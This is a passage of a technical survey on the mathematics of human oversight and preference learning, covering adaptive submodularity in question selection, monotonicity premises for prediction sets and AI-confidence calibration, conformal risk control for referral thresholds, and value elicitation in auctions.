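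EC² also assigns value to the first half of a useful combination. The two joke questions from the previous section provide 0 bits and then 1 bit about whether a reviewer treats two political parties alike, and that increase violates adaptive submodularity. Two of the four possible answer patterns treat the parties alike and two don't, so there are four pairs containing one pattern of each kind. The first joke question leaves one pattern of each kind, which removes three of the four pairs, and the second question removes the last pair. The gains under EC² are therefore 3/4 and 1/4, which diminish as the theorem requires.

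Golovin and colleagues prove that this objective is adaptive submodular and monotone. They also prove that the average number of questions is at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times the lowest possible average, where p is the prior probability of the least likely copy. With 1,000 candidates and one wrong answer in 100, there are 100,000 copies and the factor is about 24. But their proof relies on the average-cost theorem that Golovin and Krause later corrected, and the corrected theorem squares the factor, to about 577.

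Even the original factor is useful only if few patterns of error are possible. If each of 100 answers is wrong independently 20% of the time, the least likely copy of a candidate has 100 errors, and the factor is about 337. The pool has only 100 questions, so the bound rules nothing out.

This weakness arises because EC² gives a question credit for removing relevant pairs even when the answer leaves the odds between the two conclusions unchanged. Suppose we add an irrelevant question to the joke example, which the reviewer answers "yes" or "no" with equal probability whatever their views on the parties. Each of the four answer patterns now has two copies, which makes 16 relevant pairs. The irrelevant question eliminates one copy of each pattern and so removes 12 of the pairs, the same 3/4 as a joke question.

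### Volume removal and identical options

The same weakness appears in a simpler form in a method for teaching robots. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) presents an algorithm that shows a person two possible movements of a robot or car and asks which is better. The algorithm chooses the pair expected to remove the most "volume" from the space of reward functions, and the paper proves a bound on the number of rounds it needs to converge.

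The logistic choice model that such methods use gives every answer a nonzero probability under every reward function, so no answer eliminates a candidate. Volume removal instead multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability of the person's answer under that candidate. The volume removed is the drop in total weight. A Bayesian update would normally rescale the weights to add up to 1, but this objective uses the weights before rescaling.

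Let p be the predicted probability that the person picks the left-hand option. If they pick it, a fraction p of the total weight remains; otherwise, 1 − p remains. The expected fraction removed is therefore 2p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 1/2 at p = 1/2. A question gets the highest score when each answer is predicted to be equally likely, whether or not the answer depends on the person's preferences.

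Bıyık and colleagues used this to prove the earlier result about identical options. When both options are the same movement, every reward function gives each option probability 1/2, so either answer halves every weight. More generally, a question with K identical options removes 1 − 1/K of the weight, which is the maximum for K options. After ten such two-option questions, each candidate has 1/1,024 of its original weight. The algorithm has "removed" 99.9% of the volume, but all the weights have shrunk by the same factor, so rescaling them restores the original prior.

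The useless question can even score higher than a useful one. Consider again the user who prefers either careful or short answers and picks their preferred style 80% of the time. At even odds, a useful question and a pair of identical options both score 1/2. If the user then picks the longer answer, the odds move to 80–20 and the predicted probability of another long pick is 68%. The useful question now scores 2 × 0.68 × 0.32 ≈ 0.435, while identical options still score 0.5. A perfect optimiser would choose identical options now and, because the user's answers to them don't change the odds, in every later round too.

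Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal worked in experiments because its optimisation problem is hard to solve. The set of possible movements is continuous, and the score has many local peaks across it. A standard optimiser climbs to a peak near its starting point, where the two movements are usually different. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, likewise writes that volume removal works "not despite the local optima, but thanks to them". A better optimiser could therefore make the robot's questions worse, even though the method has a guarantee.

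Allowing people to answer "about equal" helps only a little. With the setting Bıyık and colleagues used, a pair of identical movements gets this answer 46% of the time and removes 0.642 of the weight on average. The maximum for three possible answers is 0.667, so the identical pair is no longer the best question, but it is still close to the best.

### A guarantee that its proposers withdrew

Bıyık and colleagues recommended information gain instead, because it subtracts the person's own uncertainty when answering and so favours questions that are hard for the robot to predict but easy for the person to answer. A robot that splits a range of speeds in half might ask whether someone prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The robot can't predict the answer, but the person can hardly tell the two speeds apart, so the information gain is close to zero.

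They also stated a guarantee that the greedy algorithm needs at most ln(1/ε) times as many questions as the best sequence to get a share 1 − ε of its information. To prove this, they noted that information gain is monotone and submodular and cited the 1978 theorem of Nemhauser, Wolsey and Fisher. That theorem is about sets chosen in advance, whereas their robot chooses each question after seeing the previous answers. The group later withdrew the claim, explaining that information gain is submodular but not adaptive submodular.

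Suppose the overseer is 90% sure that the user prefers careful answers. A question of the usual kind is then worth 0.105 bits. If the user picks the longer answer, as expected, a second such question is worth only 0.031 bits. If the user picks the shorter one, the probability of "careful" drops to 69% and the second question is worth 0.239 bits. Averaged over both cases, the second question is worth 0.085 bits, less than the first, as submodularity requires. But the increase from 0.105 to 0.239 bits after the unexpected answer violates adaptive submodularity.

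Errors in the answers make this possible. When people answer without error, information gain and elimination choose the same yes-or-no questions, so the bounds for elimination apply to both.

The same gap affects another result in the paper. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a cost and prove that the robot should stop as soon as no question's expected information exceeds its cost. Their proof compares stopping only with fixed sequences of further questions. Suppose each question in the example above has a cost of 0.11 bits. The first question is expected to provide 0.105 bits, so the rule stops immediately. But the overseer could ask it anyway and continue only if the answer is surprising. This plan loses 0.005 bits on the first question and, 26% of the time, gains a net 0.129 bits on the second, for an average net gain of about 0.03 bits. The rule therefore stops too early, though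 the loss here is small. In the paper's simulations, the rule came close to the best possible total.

The algorithm may still perform well without a proof, and the guarantee still holds for a batch fixed in advance. But Golovin and colleagues constructed cases in which greedy information gain requires on the order of n/log n times as many questions as the optimum, where n is the number of hypotheses. In these cases, the aim is to identify a group of hypotheses instead of a single one. As with the joke questions, the cause is that some tests are useful only in combination.

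### Information gain against volume removal

Information gain did better in the 2019 experiments, despite the faulty guarantee. Bıyık and colleagues simulated 100 random reward functions on each of four tasks, including driving a car and tossing an object into a basket. Their algorithm picked from 500,000 candidate questions. Information gain learned faster than volume removal on all four tasks, with or without the "about equal" option, and the simulated users made fewer wrong choices, especially in the early questions.

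They then tested the methods on people, 15 in the driving and tossing simulations and 12 with a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, half from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. People found the questions from information gain easier in all three settings. They said they couldn't tell apart several of the pairs from volume removal. Finally, participants in the two simulations saw one movement optimised for each learned reward function, and significantly preferred the one from information gain.

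This is decent evidence for choosing information gain over volume removal. The last comparison is particularly useful because it measures whether people like the result, which neither theorem covers. But the samples were small, and each reward function was a weighted sum of a few known features. The human study also had no group with random questions, so it can't show how much either method improves on them.

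### When the questions change the person

Adaptive submodularity treats φ as fixed before the first question. Golovin and Krause note that it doesn't directly address problems in which choosing an item changes the hidden state. Asking a person questions may well change that state, and an adaptive method makes the resulting order effects harder to remove. A researcher can randomise the order of a fixed batch and average over it, but can't do the same with an adaptive policy, because each answer determines what comes next.

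In the search for the reviewer's cut-off, for example, the algorithm shows a harsher reply after every acceptance and a milder one after every rejection. If replies seem harsher after mild ones and milder after harsh ones, the reviewer will tend to alternate between accepting and rejecting. The algorithm would treat this alternation as information about the cut-off.

Bıyık describes a similar problem in driving. A user watches another car cut in and prefers that their own car slow down. The sudden braking frustrates them, and in the next clip they prefer to block the other car. A learner that assumes one fixed reward function treats this change as noise. Bıyık instead models a user who switches between moods, each with its own reward function. The probability of a switch depends on the clip the user has just seen. Each query starts with a clip that sets the mood, followed by choices that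 each continue from the one before.

This makes the model more realistic, but the algorithm must now estimate several reward functions and the rules for switching between them. The mood also changes during the questioning, so the theorems for a fixed φ don't apply directly.

### Active against random questions

Random selection is the natural baseline for all these methods. It needs no model of the person, and it can't get stuck asking about identical options.

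How much active selection can improve on random questioning depends on how much the questions differ in informativeness. In the search for a cut-off, a random question soon becomes useless because its answer is already known, so active selection is far faster. The advantage is usually smaller when learning preferences. If people pick the option they prefer 80% of the time, no two-option question can provide more than 0.278 bits. If a random question provides 0.14 bits on average, perfect selection can at best roughly double the speed of learning. A larger speedup requires a pool in which most questions provide almost no information.

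Active selection can also do worse than random. Golovin and colleagues simulated people choosing between lotteries and tried to identify which of four economic theories best explained the choices. With errors in the answers, three active methods performed significantly worse than random questions:

- generalised binary search
- picking the question with the least predictable answer
- picking the question that most improves the next decision

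Information gain beat random selection, and a fast approximation of EC² did better than both. When the simulation included uncertainty about each theory's parameters, the approximation no longer beat information gain, but both still beat random selection. The second method in the list has the same flaw as volume removal, because it gives the highest scores to questions whose answers are close to coin tosses.

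In robotics the results are mostly positive. Sadigh and colleagues found that volume removal, despite its theoretical faults, learned faster than non-active methods in a driving simulator. However, Bıyık and colleagues found that information gain was only slightly better than random questions at avoiding wrong answers. It was clearly better than volume removal, which did worse than random on that measure.

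Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, ran a broader test with neural networks. Neural reward models have too many parameters for an exact posterior, so researchers must approximate the uncertainty that active methods rely on. Zhou and Biyik compared five approximations on 12 simulated control tasks, such as running, twirling a pen and moving through a maze. They gave each approximation 60 questions per task, repeated every experiment with 12 random seeds, and measured how well the learned model predicted preferences on new pairs.

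Of the three selection rules tested, only information gain matched or beat random selection for all five approximations. The other two rules picked questions by the entropy of the predicted answer and by disagreement between sampled models, and each did worse than random for at least one approximation. This agrees with the lottery experiment 16 years earlier. An overseer can't assume that choosing questions by uncertainty will do at least as well as choosing them at random.

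The choice of model also mattered a great deal. Zhou and Biyik's approximation did as well as or better than the other four even when all the questions were random. When they used the learned reward models to train policies, the policies from all the active methods performed similarly, as well as or slightly worse than policies trained on the true reward. Differences in how well reward models predict preferences may therefore matter little for the systems trained on them.

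In the main experiments, Zhou and Biyik generated the answers from the Bradley–Terry formula. They also tried labels from a crowd of human annotators, which none of the five methods predicted very well. They attribute this to disagreement between annotators, which a model of a single reward function can't represent, however well the questions are chosen.

The language-model savings described earlier for Dope and for the method of Asghari and colleagues look more favourable, but in both cases a choice model produced the answers. Asghari and colleagues also compare a complete training system with conventional training, so their saving can't be attributed to question selection alone. Zhou and Biyik write that it is unclear whether their approach will work for reward models as large as today's foundation models.

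These methods may also ask questions about distinctions of no practical importance. *A Generalized Acquisition Function* (2024) observes that volume removal and information gain both try to reduce uncertainty about the reward function's parameters. In large networks, many parameter settings rank all outputs almost identically, so telling them apart has little practical use. EC² avoids this problem in principle because it ignores pairs whose difference doesn't matter, but someone must first decide which differences matter.

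## Monotonicity: whether people do better with narrower choices and more confident advice

The algorithms in the last two sections choose questions to learn what a person wants. Other oversight tasks have a right answer, such as whether an AI agent's action will cause harm. An algorithm can help with these tasks by narrowing the person's options, showing the AI's confidence, or letting the AI handle some cases alone. Each kind of help has a setting to tune. In this section, monotonicity means that performance only moves in one direction as the setting changes, which makes tuning easier. Earlier, for sets of questions, it meant that adding a question never lowers the value of a batch.

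### Shorter lists of options

Suppose reviewers sort blurred pictures into 16 categories and must choose from a list of labels to which a classifier gives a high enough probability. Conformal prediction builds such lists. It scores each label as 1 minus the classifier's probability for that label, and lists every label that scores at or below a cut-off. It sets the cut-off using calibration examples with known answers, so that the list includes the right label for a share 1 − α of them. On new cases from the same source, the list then contains the right label about 1 − α of the time.

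A larger α gives shorter lists, and each list contains all the shorter ones. Shorter lists are easier to choose from, but they omit the right answer more often, and then the person is bound to be wrong. The best α therefore depends on how people choose from the lists.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, search for the best α without a formula for how people choose. They state two premises about nested lists that contain the right answer. Interventional monotonicity means that people are at least as likely to be right with the shorter list. The stronger premise, counterfactual monotonicity, means that anyone who is right with the longer list would also have been right with the shorter one on the same case, with everything else unchanged.

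No experiment can test the counterfactual version, because nobody can see the same case for the first time with two different lists. For example, two people might both guess at random, which *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) includes among its models of how people use such lists. One shuffles all 16 labels in their head and picks the first one that is on the list. If the right label comes first among four options, it also comes first among any two of them that include it, so this person satisfies the premise. The other picks at random each time from whatever list they see. They could be right with four options and wrong with two, which violates the premise. Both people are right a quarter of the time with four options and half the time with two, and their answers look the same in any experiment.

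More generally, the premise holds for anyone who has a ranking of the labels in mind and picks the highest-ranked one on the list. It can fail if the list changes what the person notices. Seeing "cat" next to "dog" might prompt someone to look at the ears and so recognise the dog.

### Testing the middle list

Successive elimination is a standard algorithm for finding the best α. In each pass, it tries every remaining α on one case. It keeps a running accuracy and margin of error for each α and discards any that is clearly worse than another. With m candidates, the first pass takes m human answers.

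Counterfactual monotonicity reduces this to about log₂ m. The algorithm shows a person the list for the middle α and then learns the right label, which gives three possible outcomes.

1. The person is right. They would also have been right with any shorter list that contains the right label, and wrong with any that doesn't.
2. The person is wrong, although the list contained the right label. They would also have been wrong with every longer list.
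3. The list didn't contain the right label. The shorter lists don't either, so the person would have been wrong with those too.

Each outcome settles about half of the remaining candidate lists. The algorithm then tests the middle one of those left on a new case, and repeats this until every list has a result. With 120 candidates, a pass needs about 7 answers instead of 120.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez state that this improves the bound on regret after t of T rounds from order √(mt log T) to order √(t log m log T). If constants are ignored, the new bound is about 4 times smaller for m = 120 candidates and 10 times smaller for m = 1,000.

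However, the proof seems to have a gap. It treats the inferred results as a fair sample of how people would do with each list, but the results the algorithm can infer depend on whether the person was right. A wrong answer with the middle list can count against the longer lists, while a right answer never counts in their favour.

Suppose the longest of three lists always contains the right label, and people are right 85% of the time with it. The middle list contains the right label in 90% of cases, and when it does, people choose it 90% of the time, so they are right 81% of the time overall. People do much worse with the shortest list. In 9% of passes, someone chooses wrongly from the middle list even though it contains the right label, and the algorithm records a failure for the longest list. In the other 91%, it tests the longest list on a new case and records a success 85% of the time.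 The longest list's recorded accuracy is therefore about 77%, below the middle list's 81%. With enough data, the algorithm discards the longest list, although it is the best one, and its regret then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, even if the premise holds exactly.

### What people did with the lists

The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is. For the ImageNet16H-PS dataset, 2,751 online participants gave 194,407 answers about 1,200 noisy images in 16 categories. Together they saw every list the method could produce for each image. The classifier alone was right 84.8% of the time, and people without a list 76.0%.

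Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez grouped the images by difficulty and looked only at lists that contained the right label. People were more accurate with shorter lists, except on easy images, where almost everyone was right regardless of length. This exception is little evidence against the premise, which allows accuracy to be the same for shorter and longer lists.

The premise is about each image, but the comparison averages over many. Shorter lists could make people do worse on some images without changing the average much. The dataset has only about ten answers for each combination of image and list, which is too few to check whether this happens.

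The researchers then used the recorded answers to simulate 1,080 rounds of tuning with six algorithms. Two of these inferred results without the premise, relying only on the assumptions that a person can't be right when the list lacks the right label and that the person would give the same answer to an identical list. The two algorithms that used the full premise had clearly lower regret, which Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez take as a sign that the premise may roughly hold. This is a weak sign, because the sampling problem above biases the algorithm toward shorter lists, which would also lower regret if the best lists were short.

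A sensitivity analysis shuffled the right and wrong answers among the lists that contained the right label, for a share of the images. Even with every image shuffled, the α that one of the paper's algorithms found gave an accuracy only 3.8% below the best possible. But shuffling only removes the relationship between list length and accuracy. A harder test would use a population that does systematically worse with shorter lists.

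Participants who could choose "Other" and give a label that wasn't on the list did worse, at every competitive setting, than those who had to choose from the list. The option helped some participants answer correctly when the right label was missing, but those who had it were wrong more often when the right label was on the list. This finding doesn't depend on either premise, and it is perhaps the most useful one for designers.

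These results come from one image task with non-expert participants. *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) extends the approach to a series of decisions, again with a large human study, but the task was a toy game about fighting wildfires.

### People who would have been right alone

Restricting people's choices can raise their average accuracy but still cause harm in particular cases. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) defines harm as a case that a person would have got right alone but gets wrong when choosing from the restricted list. How precisely we can estimate this harm depends on which assumption we accept.

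Suppose people choose the right label on their own in 76% of cases, and the list contains the right label in 95%. Suppose also that in 2% of cases, the person would have been right on their own but the list omits the right label. Under counterfactual monotonicity, these are the only cases where the list does harm, so the harm is exactly 2%.

Under interventional monotonicity, a list that contains the right label could mislead some people while helping others. The share it misleads is at most the share who are wrong with the list, which is at most the share who are wrong without it on the same cases. In this example, that last share is 21%, so the harm is between 2% and 23%.

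Straitouri and colleagues likewise found that the gap between the two bounds on harm was often large on real data. They tested interventional monotonicity again, separately for each label, and it held except on easy images. So interventional monotonicity, which experiments support, leaves the harm quite uncertain, and getting a precise figure requires the other premise, which can't be tested. Even by the precise figure, every system that restricted choices caused some harm. On the noisiest images, the most accurate systems exceeded a 1% limit on harm.

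### Confidence that rises with the risk

An AI can also leave the person's options open and give them a probability, such as the probability that an agent's action is harmful. The usual advice is to calibrate these probabilities, so that 60% of the actions rated at 60% turn out to be harmful. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) proves that calibration isn't enough for good decisions.

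In this example, a reviewer is either worried or unworried about each action before seeing the AI's figure. The four combinations below are equally common, and each entry is the true chance of harm.

| | AI gives 40% | AI gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer unworried | 35% | 25% |
| Reviewer worried | 45% | 95% |

Each column averages to the AI's figure, so the AI is perfectly calibrated. The reviewer's worry is informative too, since harm is more common in the second row. But if blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 30%, an unworried reviewer should block when the AI's rating is 40% and allow when it is 60%. This could happen if many of the 60% ratings come from a command that looks alarming but the reviewer recognises as routine. A reviewer who becomes stricter as the AI's rating rises can't follow the best policy, and few people would think to become more lenient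 instead.

Human alignment rules out such reversals. Let h be the person's confidence that the outcome will occur, and b the AI's. Alignment is perfect if

P(outcome | h, b) ≤ P(outcome | h′, b′) whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′.

At least one optimal policy then never reverses. If the largest violation of this inequality is small, the best policy that never reverses is only slightly worse than the optimum. One way to achieve alignment is to calibrate the AI separately at each level of the person's confidence. In the example, the AI would then give the four figures in the table, but the reviewer would have to state their own view first.

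### How alignment speeds up learning

People usually have to learn from experience when to follow an AI. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how much alignment helps a learner who makes T yes-or-no decisions and sees the true outcome after each one. Let |H| be the number of confidence levels the person uses and |B| the number the AI uses.

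Without alignment, each combination of levels may need its own rule, and experience with one combination gives no information about the others. The paper proves that every learner has regret of at least order √(|H||B|T) on some problem.

Under perfect alignment, the best policy for each level h is to act when the AI's confidence is above a threshold. Each past case at level h shows how every possible threshold would have performed. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality bounds the estimation error for all thresholds at once, however many there are. A simple algorithm therefore achieves regret of order √(|H|T log T), which doesn't depend on the number of AI confidence levels.

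The bound without the premise is a lower bound, so the difference isn't due to a weak proof. The two bounds differ by a factor of roughly √(|B|/log T), where |B| is the number of confidence levels the AI uses and T is the number of decisions. With 4,700 decisions, this factor is about 1.1 for 10 confidence levels and 3.4 for 100, ignoring constants. Alignment therefore matters most when the AI uses many confidence levels.

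A further theorem gives regret of order √(T log T) when |H|, the number of human confidence levels, is small compared with (log T)². But the last bound in its proof still contains a factor of |H|^(1/4), which can be treated as a constant only if |H| stays fixed as T grows.

Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested algorithms on recorded decisions from two human studies. In the first, 703 people predicted the outcome of a card game with an AI's help. The largest violation of alignment ranged from 0.06 to 0.20 across four groups. In all four, the algorithms that assumed alignment had lower regret than one that treated every combination separately.

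The second dataset has 15,063 predictions by 471 people on four tasks. Participants judged the period of a painting, whether a text was sarcastic, which US city a photo showed, and whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, given their census data.

| Task | Largest violation | Most accuracy that thresholds can lose, in theory | Did assuming alignment reduce regret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.065 | 16 points | Yes |
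| Art | 0.108 | 27 points | Yes |
| Sarcasm | 0.130 | 33 points | Yes |
| Census | 0.673 | No limit | No |

The third column applies the paper's bound for imperfect alignment, which is 2.5 times the largest violation when the goal is accuracy. The bound is weak even for the best task, and for "Census" it exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. In practice, the algorithms worked well despite small violations. They only need the outcome to become more likely as the AI's confidence rises, at each level of human confidence. This was roughly true in nearly every group and task except "Census", where the algorithms failed to learn the best policy.

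This premise is easy to check, unlike counterfactual monotonicity. An overseer can record both confidence levels and the outcomes, then see whether the frequencies rise as the premise requires.

The learners in the experiments were algorithms, so the results don't show that people learn faster with an aligned AI. The bounds also assume that the learner sees the outcome whatever they decide, but a reviewer who blocks an action often doesn't find out whether it would have caused harm. Corvelo Benz and colleagues leave the upper bound for that situation to future work.

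### Stricter thresholds for referral

In selective classification, an AI answers cases where its confidence is above a threshold θ and abstains on the rest, which can go to a person. An overseer wants to refer as few cases as possible while keeping an expected loss at or below a target α.

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to this kind of problem. It takes n calibration cases with known answers and a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and picks the smallest θ for which

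(ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ) + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 allows for the next case, whose loss is unknown. Suppose the loss is 1 when the AI makes a mistake that no person checks, and 0 otherwise. With 999 calibration cases and a target of 5%, the rule picks the lowest threshold that leaves at most 49 mistakes unchecked.

If the loss never rises as θ rises, the expected loss on the next case is at most α. The proof has three steps.

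1. Imagine that we knew all n + 1 cases and picked the smallest threshold θ* with an average loss of at most α. Any of these cases could equally well have been the new one, so the expected loss of the new case at θ* is at most α.
2. The actual rule assumes the worst about the new case, so it never picks a threshold below θ*.
3. By monotonicity, the loss at the actual threshold is no higher than at θ*.

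Only the last step uses monotonicity. Unchecked mistakes satisfy it, because a stricter threshold can turn an unchecked mistake into a referral but never the reverse.

### Why the error rate among accepted cases can rise

Overseers may care more about how often the AI is wrong when it answers. This error rate isn't monotone, because a stricter threshold can raise it. If the AI answers 100 cases and gets 5 wrong, its error rate is 5%. If a stricter threshold then refers 20 of the cases it had right, the AI makes 5 mistakes in 80 cases, or 6.25%.

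To apply conformal risk control, researchers turn the target, an error rate of at most α among accepted cases, into a loss for each case. The loss is 1 for an accepted wrong answer, 0 for an accepted right answer and α for a referral, so the average loss is at most α exactly when the target is met. Referring a wrong answer lowers its loss from 1 to α, but referring a right answer raises its loss from 0 to α.

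Without monotonicity, the rule can choose a bad threshold that looks good in the calibration data by chance. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (Aldirawi, Li and Guo, 2026) analyses a known counterexample in which every threshold except the strictest has the same expected loss, which is above the target, and calibration results are independent across thresholds. Suppose that loss is 20%, the target is 10%, and there are 100 calibration cases. Each bad threshold then has a 0.23% chance of passing calibration. With 100 bad thresholds, the rule usually reaches the strictest threshold, which has no loss, so the expected loss is about 4%. With 1,000, at least one bad threshold passes 90% of the time, and the expected loss is 18%.

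Real thresholds are less risky than those in this example, because neighbouring thresholds accept almost the same cases and so chance tends to affect their results in similar ways. More data also reduces the risk quickly, and with 1,000 calibration cases, a bad threshold in this example would almost never pass.

### Two repairs and what they cost

Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, replaces monotonicity with stability. A rule is stable if removing one case from the data hardly changes the average loss at the chosen threshold. If the change is at most β, setting the rule's target to α − β instead of α keeps the expected loss at or below α, provided that a reference rule with access to all n + 1 cases can meet the stricter target. For monotone losses, β is zero, which recovers the original guarantee.

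For the error rate among accepted cases, β is at most 2 max(α, 1 − α) E[K]/(n + 1), where K is the largest number of places the threshold moves in the confidence ranking when we remove one case. If α is 10%, n is 1,000 and E[K] is 3, β is at most about 0.005. E[K] tends to be small when the AI's confidence separates right from wrong answers well. If the error rate stays close to the target over a wide range of thresholds, removing one case can move the threshold a long way.

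Angelopoulos tested this on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photos, with 1,000 calibration cases and a target accuracy of 90%. The estimate of β was 0.006. Accuracy was very slightly below 90% without a correction and slightly above 90% with one, so the lack of monotonicity did almost no harm here. But the estimate of β came from resampling the calibration data, and Angelopoulos leaves a guarantee for that step to future work.

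If an overseer skips the correction, the loss defined above can exceed its target by at most β. The error rate among accepted cases can exceed its target by more, up to β divided by the share of cases that the AI accepts. The paper's corollary omits this division. With β = 0.006, an AI that accepts one case in ten could exceed its target error rate by 6 percentage points.

Aldirawi and colleagues avoid the need to estimate stability. They assume that the overseer chooses from a fixed grid of m thresholds and that the strictest one meets the target. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected loss then exceeds α by at most

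D = √(log(2m)/(2n)) + 1/(2√(2n log(2m))).

For 100 thresholds, D is 0.056 with 1,000 calibration cases, 0.018 with 10,000 and 0.006 with 100,000. An overseer can compensate by aiming for α − D, but with a target of 5% and 1,000 cases, α − D is negative. Using 200 thresholds instead of 100 barely changes D. Aldirawi and colleagues also prove that the excess can be of order √(log m/n) for this selection rule, so no proof can remove it without further assumptions. Under monotonicity the excess is zero, provided the strictest threshold is always safe.

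Aiming for α − D guarantees the original target of α only if the strictest threshold meets the lower target. When the loss is the error rate among accepted cases, referring every case has a loss of exactly α, so the strictest threshold misses the lower target and only the weaker guarantee of α + D remains.

An older repair makes each loss monotone by replacing it with the worst value it takes at any stricter threshold. This works for some losses but is useless here. Every right answer would be given a loss of α, because the case could be referred at a stricter threshold, and the rule would refer every case.

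The harm from restricted lists can be controlled more neatly. Under interventional monotonicity, its upper bound is the sum of two parts, one that falls as the lists get longer and one that rises. Straitouri and colleagues divide the permitted harm between them, for example 3% and 7% of a total of 10%, and apply conformal risk control to each part. Any setting that satisfies both limits is safe, but there may be no such setting.

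Aldirawi and colleagues compared the repairs on an object-detection task with a target loss of 0.33, using 3,000 random splits of the data. The loss on test images was above the target in 48% of splits with the uncorrected rule, 45% with the stability correction and 1% with the grid correction. The grid correction also kept 8.7 detected objects per image on average, compared with 5.1 for the uncorrected rule. The uncorrected rule's 48% is consistent with its guarantee, which is about the average loss. That average was close to 0.33, and a rule that meets its target on average will often be above it in a single split. An overseer who can calibrate only once may reasonably prefer the more cautious grid correction.

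### Mistakes by the people who receive the referrals

In selective classification, these losses count the AI's mistakes and treat every referral the same, whether or not the person gets it right. Suppose a stricter threshold refers 100 more cases. The AI would have got 3 of them wrong, and people get 10 wrong. Total mistakes rise by 7, even though the AI makes 3 fewer unchecked mistakes and the guarantee still holds.

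If the calibration data include a person's answer to every case, an overseer can also count human mistakes in the loss. The resulting loss isn't monotone, so it needs one of the repairs. The guarantee would also assume, as *Regression Under Human Assistance* does, that a longer queue doesn't make people less accurate.

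## Monotone and diminishing valuations of outcomes

Some elicitation methods assume monotonicity or diminishing returns in how people value outcomes, rather than in questions or performance. Monotonicity means that more of a good is never worth less to a person. Either assumption lets an algorithm draw conclusions about values people haven't reported.

### Values between two answers

Suppose two teams share 20 hours a week of an expert reviewer's time, and each can say how much a given number of hours is worth to it. Team A values 10 hours at 6 and 20 hours at 8, while Team B values them at 5 and 9. Both value zero hours at 0. An even split is worth 6 + 5 = 11 in total. Without further assumptions about these values, giving 9 hours to A and 11 to B could be worth any amount, so the even split could be arbitrarily worse.

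Under monotonicity, fewer than 10 hours are worth at most 6 to A, and more than 10 are worth at most 9 to B. A split that favours B is therefore worth at most 15 in total, and one that favours A at most 13. The even split falls short of the best split by at most 4, so its maximum regret is 4. Regret here is the loss from a single decision, not a total over rounds. Minimax-regret methods choose the option with the lowest maximum regret, which here is the even split.

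*Cooperative Negotiation in Autonomic Systems using Incremental Utility Elicitation* (Boutilier, Das and colleagues, 2012) divides computing power among programs in this way. Its algorithm finds the alternative allocation that could beat the current one by the most. It then queries each program for one more value, at the midpoint of an interval that affects the comparison. In the example, it could request A's value for 5 hours and B's for 15. If those values are 2 and 5.5, the maximum regret falls from 4 to 2. In simulations with three and four programs, regret fell roughly exponentially with the number of queries, much faster than with random or evenly spaced queries.

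In the worst case, however, a program might gain nothing until its share reaches some critical level and then gain everything at once. Boutilier and colleagues prove that, for such programs, no finite number of questions brings the maximum regret below half of the largest value at stake. With n programs, repeatedly halving every interval reaches that level within 2n(n − 1) questions per program, or 24 questions each for four programs.

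Diminishing returns rule out these late jumps. They also lower the maximum regret in the example from 4 to 2.4 without requiring another question. B's first 10 hours are worth 0.5 each on average, so later hours add at most 0.5 each. A's last 10 hours are worth 0.2 each, so earlier ones are worth at least that. Moving 8 hours from A to B therefore gains at most 8 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.4. B could have reached its ceiling of 9 at that point, so moving more hours can't raise this limit.

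Monotonicity is a safe assumption for these programs because they can leave spare computing power idle, which economists call free disposal. People can't always discard extras so easily. For example, someone who gets a longer answer from a chatbot has to read it to find the part they wanted.

### Bundles of items

Auctions that sell many items together need far more values, because a bidder may value each bundle differently. With 20 items there are 1,048,575 possible bundles. An auctioneer can ask a bidder what one bundle is worth (a value query), or set a price for every item and ask which bundle the bidder would buy (a demand query).

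| Premise about one person's values for 20 items | Value queries to learn them all, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| None | 1,048,575 |
| Monotone | At least 184,756 |
| Monotone and submodular | At least 184,756 |
| Each item adds a fixed amount | 20 |

Suppose a person values every bundle of fewer than 10 items at 0 and every bundle of more than 10 at 1. Each of the 184,756 bundles of exactly 10 could be worth either 0 or 1 without violating monotonicity, so the algorithm must ask about all of them. Submodularity doesn't remove the problem. If smaller bundles are worth 1 per item and larger bundles are worth 10 in total, each 10-item bundle could be worth either 9.5 or 10.

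An auctioneer only needs to divide the items well. Suppose there are 20 items and two people, each satisfied by any bundle of 10 or more items except one 10-item bundle. Finding a person's exception could take 184,755 questions. But each exception rules out at most one even split, so at least one of any three even splits satisfies both people, and the auctioneer can find it with six questions. Blum, Jackson and colleagues (2004) used valuations of this kind to show that dividing goods can be easy even when learning what people want is hard.

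Hudson and Sandholm (2002), in *Effectiveness of preference elicitation in combinatorial auctions*, found that the share of all values collected by selective questioning approaches zero as the number of items grows. The number of values collected can still be huge. The 184,756 bundles above are 18% of the total, and in larger auctions the corresponding share tends to zero while the count grows exponentially. *Learning Strong Substitutes Demand via Queries* (2020), which studies goods that can replace one another, notes that finding the best division requires exponential communication for general valuations.

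Submodularity is more useful when the division only has to be good, not the best possible. Lehmann, Lehmann and Nisan proved that an auctioneer gets at least half of the best total value by taking the items one at a time and giving each to the person who gains most from it. With three people and 20 items, this takes 60 value queries, compared with over three million to learn each person's value for every bundle.

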